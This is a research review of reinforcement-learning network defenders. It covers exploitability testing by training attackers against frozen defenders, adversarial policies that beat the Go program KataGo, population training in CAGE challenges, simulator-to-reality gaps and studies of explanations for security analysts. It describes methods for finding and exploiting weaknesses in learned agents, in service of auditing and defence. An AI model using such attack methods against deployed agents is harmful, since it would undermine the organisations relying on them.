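None of these performance tests involved network defence or a mixed strategy. Adding a shield after training is also risky for a defender trained through self-play. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player has learned to choose each move a third of the time, and a shield then forbids rock. If the software splits rock's share equally between the other two moves, the player chooses each of them half the time. An opponent who always plays scissors will then win half a point per game on average. The best strategy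 without rock is to play paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds of the time, which limits the average loss to a third of a point per game. It is therefore safer to train both players with the shield in place and to measure exploitability with it switched on.

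## Whether a self-play strategy holds against attackers it did not train with

In rock-paper-scissors, anyone can calculate the best reply to a given strategy by hand. No opponent, however unfamiliar, can win more on average than that reply does, so the calculation puts a limit on the strategy's average losses. Self-play aims to produce strategies with such a limit. If an expert could confirm the limit for a trained network defender, they could accept the defender's average losses without understanding its neural network. People who want readable rules or explanations doubt that anyone can confirm such a limit for a game as large as a real computer network.

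### Training an attacker against a frozen defender

Exploitability is the total that both players could gain by switching to best responses, and an organisation cares mostly about the attacker's share. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, estimate it by training an opponent. For a network defender, the method works like this:

1. Freeze the defender, so that it stops learning.
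2. Treat it as part of the environment, and train a new attacker against it by reinforcement learning.
3. Play many games between the two. The attacker's average score is an estimate of the defender's worst case.

Apart from sampling error, other opponents in the same game could win as much as the new attacker does, so a successful search proves a weakness of at least that size. A failed search proves much less, because training may have missed a stronger attacker. The estimate is therefore only a lower bound on the true weakness.

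A trained opponent can fall well short of the strongest possible attack. Timbers and colleagues tested their method on simple poker strategies whose weaknesses they could calculate exactly. Against a player that always matches the bet, their trained opponent won only 69 per cent of what a perfect opponent would have won, while an older search method based on hand-written poker knowledge won 99 per cent. Against a player that acts at random, the older method won 65 per cent and the trained opponent 99 per cent. An auditor would therefore do well to try more than one kind of search.

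Ordinary matches are an even worse guide. In a small poker game, a program trained by standard reinforcement learning lost about 1.4 points to a near-optimal player over a pair of games, one in each seat. An opponent that perfectly exploited the program's mistakes would have won 4.78. The near-optimal player plays to limit its own losses rather than to exploit mistakes, just as the equilibrium attacker in the two-server game gains nothing extra from a defender that always protects the database server.

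*AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024), a conference poster, gives the attacker's gain before and after researchers trained defenders against a growing set of attackers. In the second CAGE Challenge, the gain fell from 39.52 to −12.50. The negative figure means that the newly trained attacker scored 12.5 points less than the attackers already available. The true gain can't be negative, because an attacker can always keep its present strategy and gain nothing. Miles describes failing to find a better attack as the desired outcome, and it is encouraging, but a weak search would produce the same result. In PrimAITE, another simulator, the gain fell from 0.01938 to 0.0036, so the search there still found a small weakness.

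The gain also depends on which attacker the researchers compare with. When the defender in the two-server example always protects the database server, the equilibrium attacker can gain 1/4 by switching strategy, but an attacker that already chooses the print server every night can gain nothing. An expert should therefore ask for both the gain and the defender's score against the strongest attacker anyone has found.

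The results of the search depend on how the researchers reward the attacker. Potteiger and colleagues (2026) found that every learned attacker lowered the defenders' scores significantly more than the fixed attackers did. But one learned attacker trained without explicit rewards for progress towards its objective reached it less often than the attackers trained with such rewards. An organisation that fears losing a particular server should train an attacker to take that server.

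### Why nobody can calculate the exact answer

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) reviews proofs that games with partial observation are hard to solve in general. Finding the best joint plan for a fixed number of steps is NEXP-hard when two or more players each act on their own observations, even if they share a goal. In the worst case, the computing time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. Even a near-optimal solution is NP-hard to find, according to *Partially Observed, Multi-objective Markov Games* (2014). *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* reports that for some strategies no program can compute a best response.

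That last result doesn't apply to a contest with a fixed length and a finite number of moves, where a computer could in principle try every attacker. Fixing the defender's strategy also makes the search easier, since only the attacker still has choices to make. But the attacker still has to plan with hidden information, and *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) treats an exact best response as intractable in large games of this kind. These results concern worst cases and large games, while Hammar and Stadler's stopping game is easier to search because the attacker chooses only when to start and when to leave.

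Lanier and Vorobeychik use a learned filter to train players on networks of up to 20,000 devices. At each step, the filter picks a short list of devices, and the player can act only on those. The list for 20,000 devices is only five times as long as the list for ten. The filter makes the training practical, but the search will miss any attack that depends on a device the filter leaves out.

### Superhuman Go programs that lost to weak opponents

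The best-known evidence that self-play can leave serious weaknesses comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacks on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo had learned by self-play and was far better than any human. The researchers trained opponents against a fixed copy of it, with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The opponents won more than 97 per cent of games when KataGo played at superhuman strength, but they lost to human amateurs.

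Their most reliable trick was to lead KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group and then to capture the whole ring. People can learn the trick and can easily teach a beginner to avoid it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

| Repair | Against the original attacker | Against newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Add examples of the trick to KataGo's training | Never lost | Lost 91% of games to one that used 6% of KataGo's training computation |
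| Train attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds | Lost only a few per cent | Lost 81% to one that used less than 5% of the defender's computation |
| Use a different type of neural network | Lost 2.5% | Lost 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games after the nine rounds won only 4 per cent when the defender could search further ahead, although another attacker won 42 per cent even against a very deep search. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so an organisation that retests an updated defender only against old attacks is skipping the harder work. The newest version of KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024, so they don't show whether the Go programs of 2025 and 2026 have the same weakness.

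The main lesson for network defence is that strong average performance, even at a superhuman level, is poor evidence of how a strategy will do in the worst case. Go should have been a favourable case, and no network defender starts with all of its advantages. The rules allow only a limited set of moves, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, and the program was much better than its human opponents.

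However, the researchers could query the frozen Go program as often as they liked. An intruder gets far fewer attempts against an installed network defender, and each one may alert the staff. The limit on attempts would protect less if many organisations bought the same defender, because an attacker could buy a copy and practise on it. Go also has no hidden information, so perfect play never needs to be random. A network defender can use randomness to make a successful attack harder to repeat.

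A real intruder, unlike a Go player, can use moves that the game leaves out. *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) models some of these by giving the attacker exploits that the defender doesn't know about. The defender knows only how likely each possible exploit is. In a case study of Volt Typhoon, an attack campaign against US infrastructure, the resulting equilibrium strategies tended to do better than simple rules. But this method prepares the defender only for exploits that somebody has included in the list of possibilities.

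### Training against a population

Tseng and colleagues suggest that programs trained against a varied population might avoid such weaknesses. The pool of past versions in Hammar and Stadler's 2020 work was a simple population, and it failed to stop the players chasing each other in one scenario. The double oracle algorithm is more systematic. Researchers were already using it in security in 2019, in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, to decide which alerts to investigate, and in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* to plan defences that keep changing a system's configuration. The version that trains its players by reinforcement learning is called policy-space response oracles. It works as follows:

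1. Start with a few attackers and defenders, play every pair many times, and put the average scores in a table.
2. Solve the table as a game. The solution gives each attacker and each defender a weight, which is the probability of using it.
3. Train a new attacker against the weighted mixture of defenders, and a new defender against the weighted mixture of attackers.
4. Add both to the table and repeat, until neither newcomer does better than the mixture on its own side.

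If step 3 found exact best responses, the process would end at an equilibrium of the whole game. Because step 3 finds only responses learned through training, the process can at best reach a point where neither side can improve with the training time available.

Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, applied this to the second and fourth CAGE Challenges. In preliminary runs on the second challenge, they gave each new player 5 million training steps, and each round took about a day. To save time, they usually started new players from existing ones and trained them for 1.5 million steps. After about 20 rounds, neither side could find a significant improvement, and the process seemed to have finished. They then trained one attacker from scratch for the full 5 million steps:

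| Stage | Attacker's average score |
|---|---|
| Both mixtures after about 20 rounds | 27.30 |
| Same defenders against the attacker trained from scratch | 93.05 |
| Both mixtures after adding that attacker to the table | 29.75 |
| Final estimate | 29.63 |

The earlier searches had suggested that the attacker could gain almost nothing, but it could more than triple its score. Starting from existing players saved time but kept the search close to attacks that the defenders could already handle. The population already contained a good answer, and the defenders recovered almost all the loss by changing their weights, with no new training.

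Repeating the short search would not have revealed the problem. Palmer and colleagues later made three sets of ten short attacker runs, and each set averaged between 24.2 and 24.9, with a standard error of about half a point. The sets agreed closely because all the runs shared the same poor starting point, but their averages were below the 29.75 that the existing attackers already scored. Two further attackers trained from scratch scored 28.6 and 29.5, which is better evidence that the final defence is sound, although there was only one run of each type.

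The gain over ordinary training was still large. An attacker trained against one of the original defenders reduced that defender's score to −117.82, partly by holding privileged access to an important server about 60 per cent of the time. The final mixture scored −21.96 against the same attacker. That comparison favours the mixture, because the attacker had trained to beat the original defender. Against the strongest attackers in the final table, the mixture scored about −30, roughly a quarter of the original defender's loss.

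In the fourth CAGE Challenge, the improvement was much smaller. The original defenders scored −492.33 against the best attacker trained to beat them, and the final estimate for the mixture was −411.91. Longer attacker runs did not produce anything better.

Filling in the table takes many games. In *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) point out that 21 strategies on each side make 441 pairs, or 1,764 games at four games a pair. They prove that errors matter only in pairs where at least one side uses a strategy from its final mixture. If each mixture uses only two strategies, an auditor can check the result by playing 80 of the 441 pairs. On their two security simulators, however, they measured exploitability within fixed pools of six or seven strategies a side. A low figure there means that none of the attackers in the pool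 can exploit the defence, but a newly trained attacker still might.

Software can now run some of these stress tests automatically, as in *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026), which uses the fourth CAGE Challenge.

### Auditing a defender that randomises

Population training makes a defender harder to exploit but also harder to understand. Late in the training run on the second CAGE Challenge, Palmer and colleagues' defence was a mixture of five neural networks, each drawn with a probability of between 10 and 30 per cent. Anyone who wanted readable rules would have to extract them from all five. If the defender responded differently to the same alerts on two occasions, an analyst could not tell whether something had gone wrong or the software had drawn a different network.

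An auditor can still check the probabilities. With access to the neural network, the auditor can easily enter a situation and read off the probability of each action. If the supplier keeps the network secret, or the auditor wants to confirm that the installed software follows it, the auditor can count how often the software takes each action. This reveals some faults quickly. For example, if the software always took the most likely action, the defender in the two-server game would protect the database server every night. A correct defender does that for 16 nights in a row only about 1 per cent of the time.

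A smaller error takes longer to find. Suppose the defender should protect the database server on 75 per cent of nights but actually does so on 65 per cent. An attacker who noticed could attack the database server every night and raise the expected loss from 0.75 to 1.05. If *p*₀ is the correct rate and *p*₁ the faulty one, the number of independent nights the auditor needs is about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

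The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5 per cent chance of failing a correct defender and a 20 per cent chance of passing the faulty one.

| Actual rate | Worst-case expected loss | Nights needed to tell it from 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.05 | 157 |
| 70% | 0.90 | 610 |
| 74% | 0.78 | about 14,800 |

The auditor therefore needs about five months of nightly records to tell 75 per cent from 65 per cent, or nearly nine months to keep the chance of passing the faulty defender to 5 per cent. Telling 75 per cent from 74 per cent would take about 40 years, but an error that small hardly matters.

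The order of the actions also matters. A defender that protects the print server exactly every fourth night and the database server on the others has the correct rate of 75 per cent for the database server, but is predictable. An attacker who knows the cycle takes the print server on three nights and the database server on the fourth, for an average loss of 1.5, twice the equilibrium loss. The auditor should therefore check how often the defender protects the print server two nights running. This defender never does, whereas one that chose independently each night at the correct rate would do so about ten times in 157 nights.

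A real defender's probabilities also change with the alerts, so the auditor can count only nights or games with similar evidence. When the strategy is a mixture of whole networks, the software normally draws one network at the start of a game and uses it until the end. The auditor may then learn little more about the mixture's weights from a hundred decisions in one game than from one, and so has to count games rather than decisions.

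Emulated games are slow. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026), a study of defences for industrial equipment, 20 games of 100 steps against one attacker took about 17 hours. At that speed, 157 games would take about five and a half days for each attacker, and more games would be needed if the situation of interest didn't come up in every one. A simulator is much faster, but a count from simulated games doesn't confirm that the installed software behaves the same way.

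This counting doesn't help an incident handler who finds the database server unprotected tonight. If the software records the probability of each action along with its choice, she can at least see that the defender chose the print server with the approved probability of 25 per cent. In the two-server game, the organisation only has to keep the choice for the coming night secret. It could even publish the probability, because an attacker who knows it still can't raise the expected loss above 3/4.

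## Whether results in a simulator say anything about a real network

The limit of 3/4 in the two-server game assumes that protecting a server always works. If protection fails one time in ten, the attacker does best by attacking the database server every night, and the expected loss rises to 0.975, even though the defender still uses the approved probabilities. The arithmetic behind the limit is correct, but it was done for a different game from the one the organisation is playing.

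An operator has to approve what the defender will do to real machines, but most of the evidence discussed so far is limited to simulations or models. Explanations usually describe simulated games, contest scores are averages over such games, and a certificate covers only a stated model.

### Where the model and the network differ

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, which grew out of a workshop of 25 specialists, gives two reasons why simulators differ from real networks. Simulated machines, users and attackers may not behave like real ones. Researchers also have to reduce a network's continuous activity to numbered steps, a list of possible actions and a single reward, even with a perfect copy of the network. The specialists complained in particular about "magic" observations, such as a flag showing the defender that a host is compromised, which no real monitoring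 tool can reliably provide.

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues trained defenders in a simulator, then tested them on 37 virtual machines with simulated office workers and an automated attack tool. The defender could switch a machine off or block its traffic to other parts of the network. They describe candidly what went wrong:

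| Part of the model | Assumption | What happened on the virtual machines |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | The defender can shut the attacker out completely | The machine where the attack began had no monitoring software, so the defender could neither see it nor act on it |
| Timing | Alerts describe the present | Some alerts about a machine arrived after the defender had switched it off |
| Alert noise | Alerts match the attacker's steps | Even with no users or attacker, each possible attack step had a 1.7 per cent chance of a false alert every 30 seconds |
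| Users | A machine that the defender switches off stays off | Simulated users switched machines back on |
| Effects of actions | Every command works | Some commands never ran because a queue was full, and blocking a machine's traffic also stopped its alerts |

The researchers corrected the blocking command and stopped the users from switching machines on, but nobody noticed the missing monitoring software until the tests were over. An expert could not have found any of these problems by studying the policy. Suppose a decision tree has the rule "if a machine shows signs of attack, block its traffic". An analyst could agree with that rule and install it, but the first version of the blocking command would still have left the defender unable to observe the machine.

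### An audit of the fourth CAGE Challenge

A score may be a poor guide even to what happened inside the simulator. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (November 2026), Rice, Park and Kwasinski examined the fourth CAGE Challenge by rerunning the two defenders whose code and trained weights are public. KEEP, which uses a graph neural network, came fifth of 14 entries, and none of the four teams above it released code. H-MARL Expert, which makes decisions at two levels, came out after the contest. Both defenders trained against the challenge's scripted attacker, so the audit does not test self-play, but self-play in the same simulator follows the same rules.

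| Measurement | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | −193.68 | −129.53 |
| Reproduced score, average of four runs | −191.34 | −131.34 |
| One run of 100 games, used for the comparisons below | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Same games, without the check for busy agents | −286.90 | −282.41 |
| Same games, against an attacker focused on disruption | −1,115.65 | −842.76 |
| Share of the loss from charges for Restore | 41.4% | 27.3% |

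Chance could explain both published scores. Rice and colleagues found that the scores measure less than readers tend to assume, though they do not dispute the scores themselves.

In this challenge, a Restore takes five steps. If an agent receives another command during that time, the simulator discards that command without an error message, and the official record shows the agent as asleep. If the discarded command was a Restore, the team still loses 1 point. The standard observations do not show whether an agent is busy, but both reference defenders include extra code that checks.

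When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL's check, it sent about 146 more Restores per game, all of which the simulator discarded. The actions that ran were identical at every step of all 100 games, with or without the check, yet the loss more than doubled. Someone comparing only the two scores would conclude that one defender was much better, although both did exactly the same things to the network.

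Logs are misleading in a similar way. A log of commands includes actions that never happened, and a log of completed actions omits commands that the simulator discarded. The audit gives an example from the earlier trial of language models as defenders. In 101 of the 499 actions and reasons recorded in one game, the model noted that its decoy was still being set up and ordered an analysis anyway. The simulator discards any such order that arrives while the agent is busy, so an analyst who checked those reasons may have been checking reasons for actions that never happened.

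This also affects people who want to overrule a defender. Rice and colleagues wrote a simple supervisor that had access to which machines were compromised and ordered Restores. When it sent orders without checking whether agents were busy, only 60.5 per cent of them ran on KEEP and 35.8 per cent on H-MARL. About 99 per cent ran when it waited for an idle agent. An incident handler who takes manual control therefore needs confirmation that each command has run.

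**Random choices.** The challenge's evaluation script fixes the random numbers that set up each game, but not the ones the defender uses to choose its actions. Rice and colleagues replayed the same 100 games with different random draws for those actions and found that KEEP's random choices accounted for 88.9 per cent of the variance in single-game results. An expert reading the log of one bad game therefore can't easily tell whether the situation was hard or KEEP's random choices were unlucky.

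Even an average over 100 games has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The top two entries in the league table are 4.65 points apart, so if their scores are as noisy as KEEP's, the gap is too small to show which is better. The results page gives one average per entry, without the confidence intervals that Kiely and colleagues published for the second challenge.

KEEP would be easier to understand if it always took its most likely action, but that change lowered its score from −187.32 to −552.22 in the same 100 games. An expert who reviews a deterministic version of a defender is therefore reviewing a different defender. The attacker was scripted and could not have learned to exploit a predictable defender, so the drop must have another cause. Perhaps KEEP gets stuck repeating an unhelpful action when it cannot choose at random.

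KEEP's loss includes 77 points per game for Restores, a penalty missing from the challenge's published reward tables but included in the scoring formula for the second challenge. H-MARL restores about half as often. This penalty accounts for 40 of the 51 points between the two defenders, so without it the gap would shrink to about 11 points if both behaved exactly as before. An organisation that can rebuild a workstation in minutes might therefore see little difference between them, while a factory that has to stop a production line might prefer H-MARL more strongly than the scores suggest.

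Rice and colleagues repaired some faults in KEEP's training program and trained the defender from scratch with three different random starts. The final scores were −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97. Two of the runs were still improving when training stopped, so part of the difference may reflect how fast each one learned. Even so, an expert's approval can cover only the weights that the expert examined. If a supplier retrains the defender for a software update, the new version needs its own review, even if the supplier followed the same procedure.

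Once the standard attacker fully controls a machine, it spends half its moves there looking for more machines until it has searched that part of the network. Rice and colleagues adjusted its probabilities by hand so that it moved faster, returned to machines it already held, and used almost all its moves there to disrupt services. Both defenders lost about six times as much against this version, although it had no new actions and did no learning. Ranking defenders by their results against the standard attacker would not reveal this weakness.

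The audit also compared two definitions of a correct Restore. The attacker held the machine in 45.6 per cent of KEEP's Restores. If a Restore also counts as correct whenever the machine has had an alert since it was last cleaned, the figure for the same Restores is 71.6 per cent. Rice and colleagues found a published comparison that reports such a percentage without defining it. They ask researchers to state five things with every score: the exact version of the defender, how it was sampled and how far the results spread, what was scored and in which scenario, which attacker it faced, and whether any counts refer to commands or completed actions. None of the five published tables they read included enough information to compare its scores with others.

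These faults belong to one simulator, and some cannot occur in others. In the second CAGE Challenge, for instance, every action takes one step, so no agent is ever busy. But problems of this kind are common. Of the 66 papers that McFadden and colleagues reviewed, 39 left some part of the simulated task unclear, such as what the defender observes or how it is rewarded. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) moved an attacker from its own simulator, where it won 99.1 per cent of games, to another. It won 47.4 per cent there, even after they had matched up the inputs and actions.

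### How the reward changes the defender

Someone has to choose the penalty for using Restore, and that choice affects both what the defender learns and how it is scored. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, compared several reward rules in two simulators, one a corrected version of the second CAGE Challenge. They trained 25 defenders for each combination of settings and tested each in 1,000 games, always against scripted attackers.

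Bates and colleagues compared defenders trained on different rewards, so they needed a measure that didn't depend on any of them. The usual rewards are based only on the state of the network at the end of each step. If an attacker who holds two machines takes a third, and the defender cleans it within the same step, the reward is based on two compromised machines. Bates and colleagues instead used the highest number compromised at any point in the step, which in this example is three.

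In the simpler simulator, the defenders that did best on average received a reward of +1 when no machine was compromised and −1 when all of them were. Those that received only the +1 came second. Defenders that lost a point for every compromised machine did worse, and adding penalties for particular actions made the results worse still. Defenders did worst when their only reward was −1 for losing every machine, probably because they received no penalty as long as one machine remained uncompromised.

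The plain rewards also produced defenders that used disruptive actions sparingly, although nothing penalised those actions directly. An expert therefore can't judge how much a defender will disrupt users by checking whether its reward penalises disruption, and has to count the defender's restores and isolations instead. The finding also depends on the defender receiving the reward often during training, which is easy in a simulated network that starts clean but might not happen where an intruder is present from the start.

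### What emulation adds

Researchers who use emulation accept much of this criticism, but reply that emulation lets them measure alerts on real software, run real attack commands against it, and test a defender before release. Hammar and Stadler's threshold strategies, learned through self-play, worked in emulation. But the alert statistics used in training came from the same emulation, so the result is little evidence of how the strategies would perform on a network with different traffic.

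*FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) used no hand-built simulator. It trained a defender on eight virtual machines running real services, with simulated users whose ordinary work could look like an attack, such as an administrator's routine health check that produced a port scan. The defender learned its own model of the network and practised mostly inside that model, which kept training to three days. Against a cautious attacker it scored −48, compared with −102 and −118 for two standard learning methods, −138 for a hand-written rule and −178 for doing nothing.

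That is good evidence that a defender can learn from real software and beat a sensible rule on it. But Du and Kiekintveld tested the defender on the same kind of network it had trained on, against the same two scripted attackers. Training also relied on a record of what the attacker was actually doing, which exists only when researchers run the attack themselves.

Self-play on such a testbed would be very slow. Palmer and colleagues at first gave each new player 5 million training steps. At Du and Kiekintveld's rate of five seconds a step, training one player for that long would take about 289 days, or 36 days with the testbed's eight copies of the network running in parallel. For now, researchers have to do most of their self-play in simulators and keep emulation for shorter tests.

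Defenders trained in a simulator have had mixed results outside it. Du and Kiekintveld cite an early report on the CAGE simulator in which policies trained in simulation succeeded only 66 per cent of the time in the matching emulation. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* mentions a British defence programme that moved a defender from a simulator to a test system of virtual machines and hardware with some success, but only after a great deal of engineering.

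The 37-machine test by Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues gives the most detail. Each game lasted two hours. The defender lost points for every machine the attacker held and for every machine it switched off or cut off itself. These are the average scores with simulated users present:

| Defender | Attacker that explores widely | Attacker that heads for the payroll server |
|---|---|---|
| Five people with experience of log analysis | −2,875 | −2,956 |
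| Learned, with false and missed alerts in training | −8,597 | −5,812 |
| No defence | −10,875 | −2,883 |
| Hand-written rule that reacts to every alert | −12,157 | −9,525 |
| Learned, with accurate alerts in training | −14,270 | −13,205 |

The table supports using measured alerts. Adding a 1 per cent rate of false and missed alerts to the simulator cut the defender's loss by 40 per cent against one attacker and by more than half against the other. The real rate of false alerts with users present was 3.3 per cent, so training at that rate might help further, but the researchers did not try it.

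The researchers describe the approach as still far from practical. Against the attacker that headed for the payroll server, the better learned defender lost twice as much as would have been lost with no defence. It reduced the damage from the attack but lost more by disabling machines than it saved. People did far better than the learned defenders, mainly because they were good at ignoring false alerts, though only two or three people faced each attacker. The researchers also made the learned defenders always take their most likely action, which may have put them at a disadvantage if they were anything like KEEP.

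Emulated tests can go wrong too. For several rounds the attack tool malfunctioned, and the researchers credited the defenders with stopping it. They discovered the fault only when they ran a game with no defence and the attacker still achieved nothing. From then on they began each day with an undefended game. Any organisation that tests a defender before release should do the same, because the log can show no successful attacks either when the defender is excellent or when the attack tool is broken.

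### Use in production

Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production that was trained by reinforcement learning, and they cite surveys that describe the field as at the research stage. The tests described here are consistent with that. Du and Kiekintveld call their testbed an "operational network", but they make clear that it has no real users or attackers. This is only the public evidence, and a company could be running a defender trained by reinforcement learning without announcing it. Automatic response itself is already routine, with playbooks that isolate and rebuild machines without waiting for a person.

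An organisation that wanted to be the first to try a learned defender on a real network could connect it to live alerts and record its commands without running them. After a month, the organisation would know how often the defender would have cut off staff, given its real traffic and backup schedule. It would not learn whether the commands work or how an intruder would respond to them.

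## Whether explanations help security experts find faults

Someone on the security staff would have to review a month of a learned defender's recorded commands, identify the mistakes, and then approve or reject the defender. People who favour explanations expect them to help this reviewer find more faults, but nobody appears to have tested that on a defender trained through self-play. The nearest evidence comes from people who judged alerts from learned detectors, and from students who examined agents that drive cars or play games.

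### A trial in a working security team

In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022) added SHAP explanations to a program that labels files as malicious or benign. Eleven analysts on an established team used the program while handling real incidents. For each alert, they decided whether the file needed further action, and they could open a chart of the features that had contributed to the program's label. The researchers recorded clicks and decisions in the background, before and after they introduced the chart. The analysts rarely opened it, and their decisions did not become more accurate.

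Analysts did most of their work in a system that showed only the label, while the chart was in a separate system. They combined the label with other alert data and may not have questioned it regularly. The features were low-level properties of files, and most of the people who sorted the alerts did not maintain the program. The alerts were also difficult, because other software had already dealt with easily detected malware.

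This is good evidence that busy analysts may ignore an explanation they have to look for, but much weaker evidence about a reviewer whose only task for a week is to decide whether to approve a defender. The researchers also planned to measure trust with a questionnaire, but they collected almost no answers because of the analysts' workload.

### More agreement without more faults found

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, ran a more controlled test, asking 57 people to check 20 verdicts from a program that detects attacks on drones. The participants had experience of AI but were not necessarily security experts. The researchers chose 14 correct verdicts and six wrong ones, selected so that the program's stated confidence did not reveal which were wrong.

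One group saw only the verdicts. A second had a dashboard of explanations, including SHAP scores, and a third could question a language model about the same evidence. The researchers recorded each participant's judgement before and after using the interface.

| Measurement | Verdict only | Dashboard | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the detector | 74% | 86% | 89% |
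| Correct final answers | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Correct first judgements kept when the detector was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy. But participants who questioned the language model scored barely above the 70 per cent they would have got by agreeing with every verdict.

The averages also suggest that the improvement came from explanations persuading people to accept more correct verdicts. If every answer either accepted or rejected the verdict, people who saw only verdicts accepted about 10.6 of the 14 correct ones and 4.2 of the six wrong ones. Dashboard users accepted 13 correct verdicts and 4.2 wrong ones, and users of the language model accepted 13 and 4.8. On these figures, explanations did not help people reject wrong verdicts, which a reviewer looking for faults has to do.

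This did not show in participants' trust ratings, which averaged 4.23 for the language model and 4.20 for the dashboard. Participants also rated the language model's explanations slightly more useful. The statistical tests compared all three groups at once, so the differences between the two kinds of explanation may be due to chance.

A smaller study reached a more favourable result. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, asked 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students to classify simulated alerts with the help of an AI recommendation. Each person judged four alerts with each style of explanation:

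| Explanation | Correct | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) | Reported trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Confidence bar, with a written reason on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 |

The style of explanation clearly mattered, but everyone had an explanation, so the study can't show that explanations are better than none. Rajhans does not report how often the AI was right. If it was right on 82 per cent of the alerts, people could have matched the best result by always agreeing with it. Trust rose with accuracy, but the questionnaire measured how much people trusted the AI, not whether they trusted it on the alerts it got right. Novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically. Rajhans, a manager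 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the resulting design advice as preliminary.

One way to stop people from simply agreeing is to withhold the recommendation. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that suggests which information about an alert to examine. It shows evidence for and against each type of attack but doesn't say which type is most likely. With its help, 13 non-experts classified alerts 21.1 per cent more accurately and took 24 per cent less time. The researchers did not test the suggestions separately from the explanations, so the suggestions may have produced much of this gain. They trained the assistant on records from simulated analysts, partly because expert analysts are hard to recruit.

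*Beyond the Black Box*, a theoretical paper on how people use AI advice, says the wider evidence is mixed on whether explanations prevent over-reliance. It adds that researchers often overlook the effort and fatigue that explanations can cause.

### What analysts need under time pressure

For *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 and interviewed 24 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's alerts. According to figures they cite, a centre receives an average of 3,832 alerts a day and ignores 62 per cent of them.

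The analysts wanted different explanations depending on their job. Those who sort incoming alerts wanted a short summary, the main evidence (such as a known malicious address) and a recommended next step. Those who investigate incidents wanted an account of how several alerts were connected. Only the most senior group, who hunt for hidden intruders, wanted details of the model itself. Interviewees rarely mentioned using detailed feature charts during live work, which fits what happened in Nyre-Yu and colleagues' trial. They trusted explanations more when they used local knowledge, for example that an employee had never opened a certain file at that hour.

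Participants also said they would accept less accurate AI output if the explanation seemed relevant and came with evidence. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that this preference could be dangerous, because an explanation can seem relevant even when the verdict is wrong.

Rastogi and colleagues also describe a pilot in which explanations adapted to the analyst's role reduced the average time per alert from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes. They do not say how many people took part or whether the analysts' decisions were correct. An automatic defender that acts every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, and reviewing them all at 3.3 minutes each would take about 158 hours. Staff can therefore read explanations for only a small share of the decisions, and need some way to choose which.

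In *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification*, Singh and Mulgund (2025) found that explanations shift analysts' mental effort from the alert to the explanation without removing it. They also found that scrutiny affects when analysts overrule the AI, because analysts want to be able to defend their decisions. An analyst might therefore approve a doubtful action because it came with a plausible written explanation.

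### Reviewing a policy before anyone uses it

Approving a defender differs from judging alerts because the reviewer has to assess the defender's behaviour across many situations. *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (Gros, Groß and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for experts who must certify a learned policy before use or identify its shortcomings. The policy in the paper drives a simulated car through traffic on a grid. The tool marks every place on the map where the car crashed or came within three steps of a crash, and the user can filter and replay these cases.

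They tested the tool on 68 students, half of whom had only plain replays. In the first task, students classified seven situations, for example by whether the car could have avoided an accident. Students with the tool did better on most questions, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In the second task, students had 30 minutes to find an example of each type of situation and explain it. Students with the tool gave about 15 per cent more correct answers and explained 90 per cent of them accurately, a 22 per cent improvement on the other group. Both differences were statistically significant.

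The tool therefore helped people search through the policy's behaviour, though it did part of the search itself by marking the near-crashes. The students also knew what kinds of situation to look for, and did not have to decide whether to approve the policy. In a simulator, a similar map for network defence could mark every moment when the attacker was one step from the operational server, but it could not do this for a month of live alerts.

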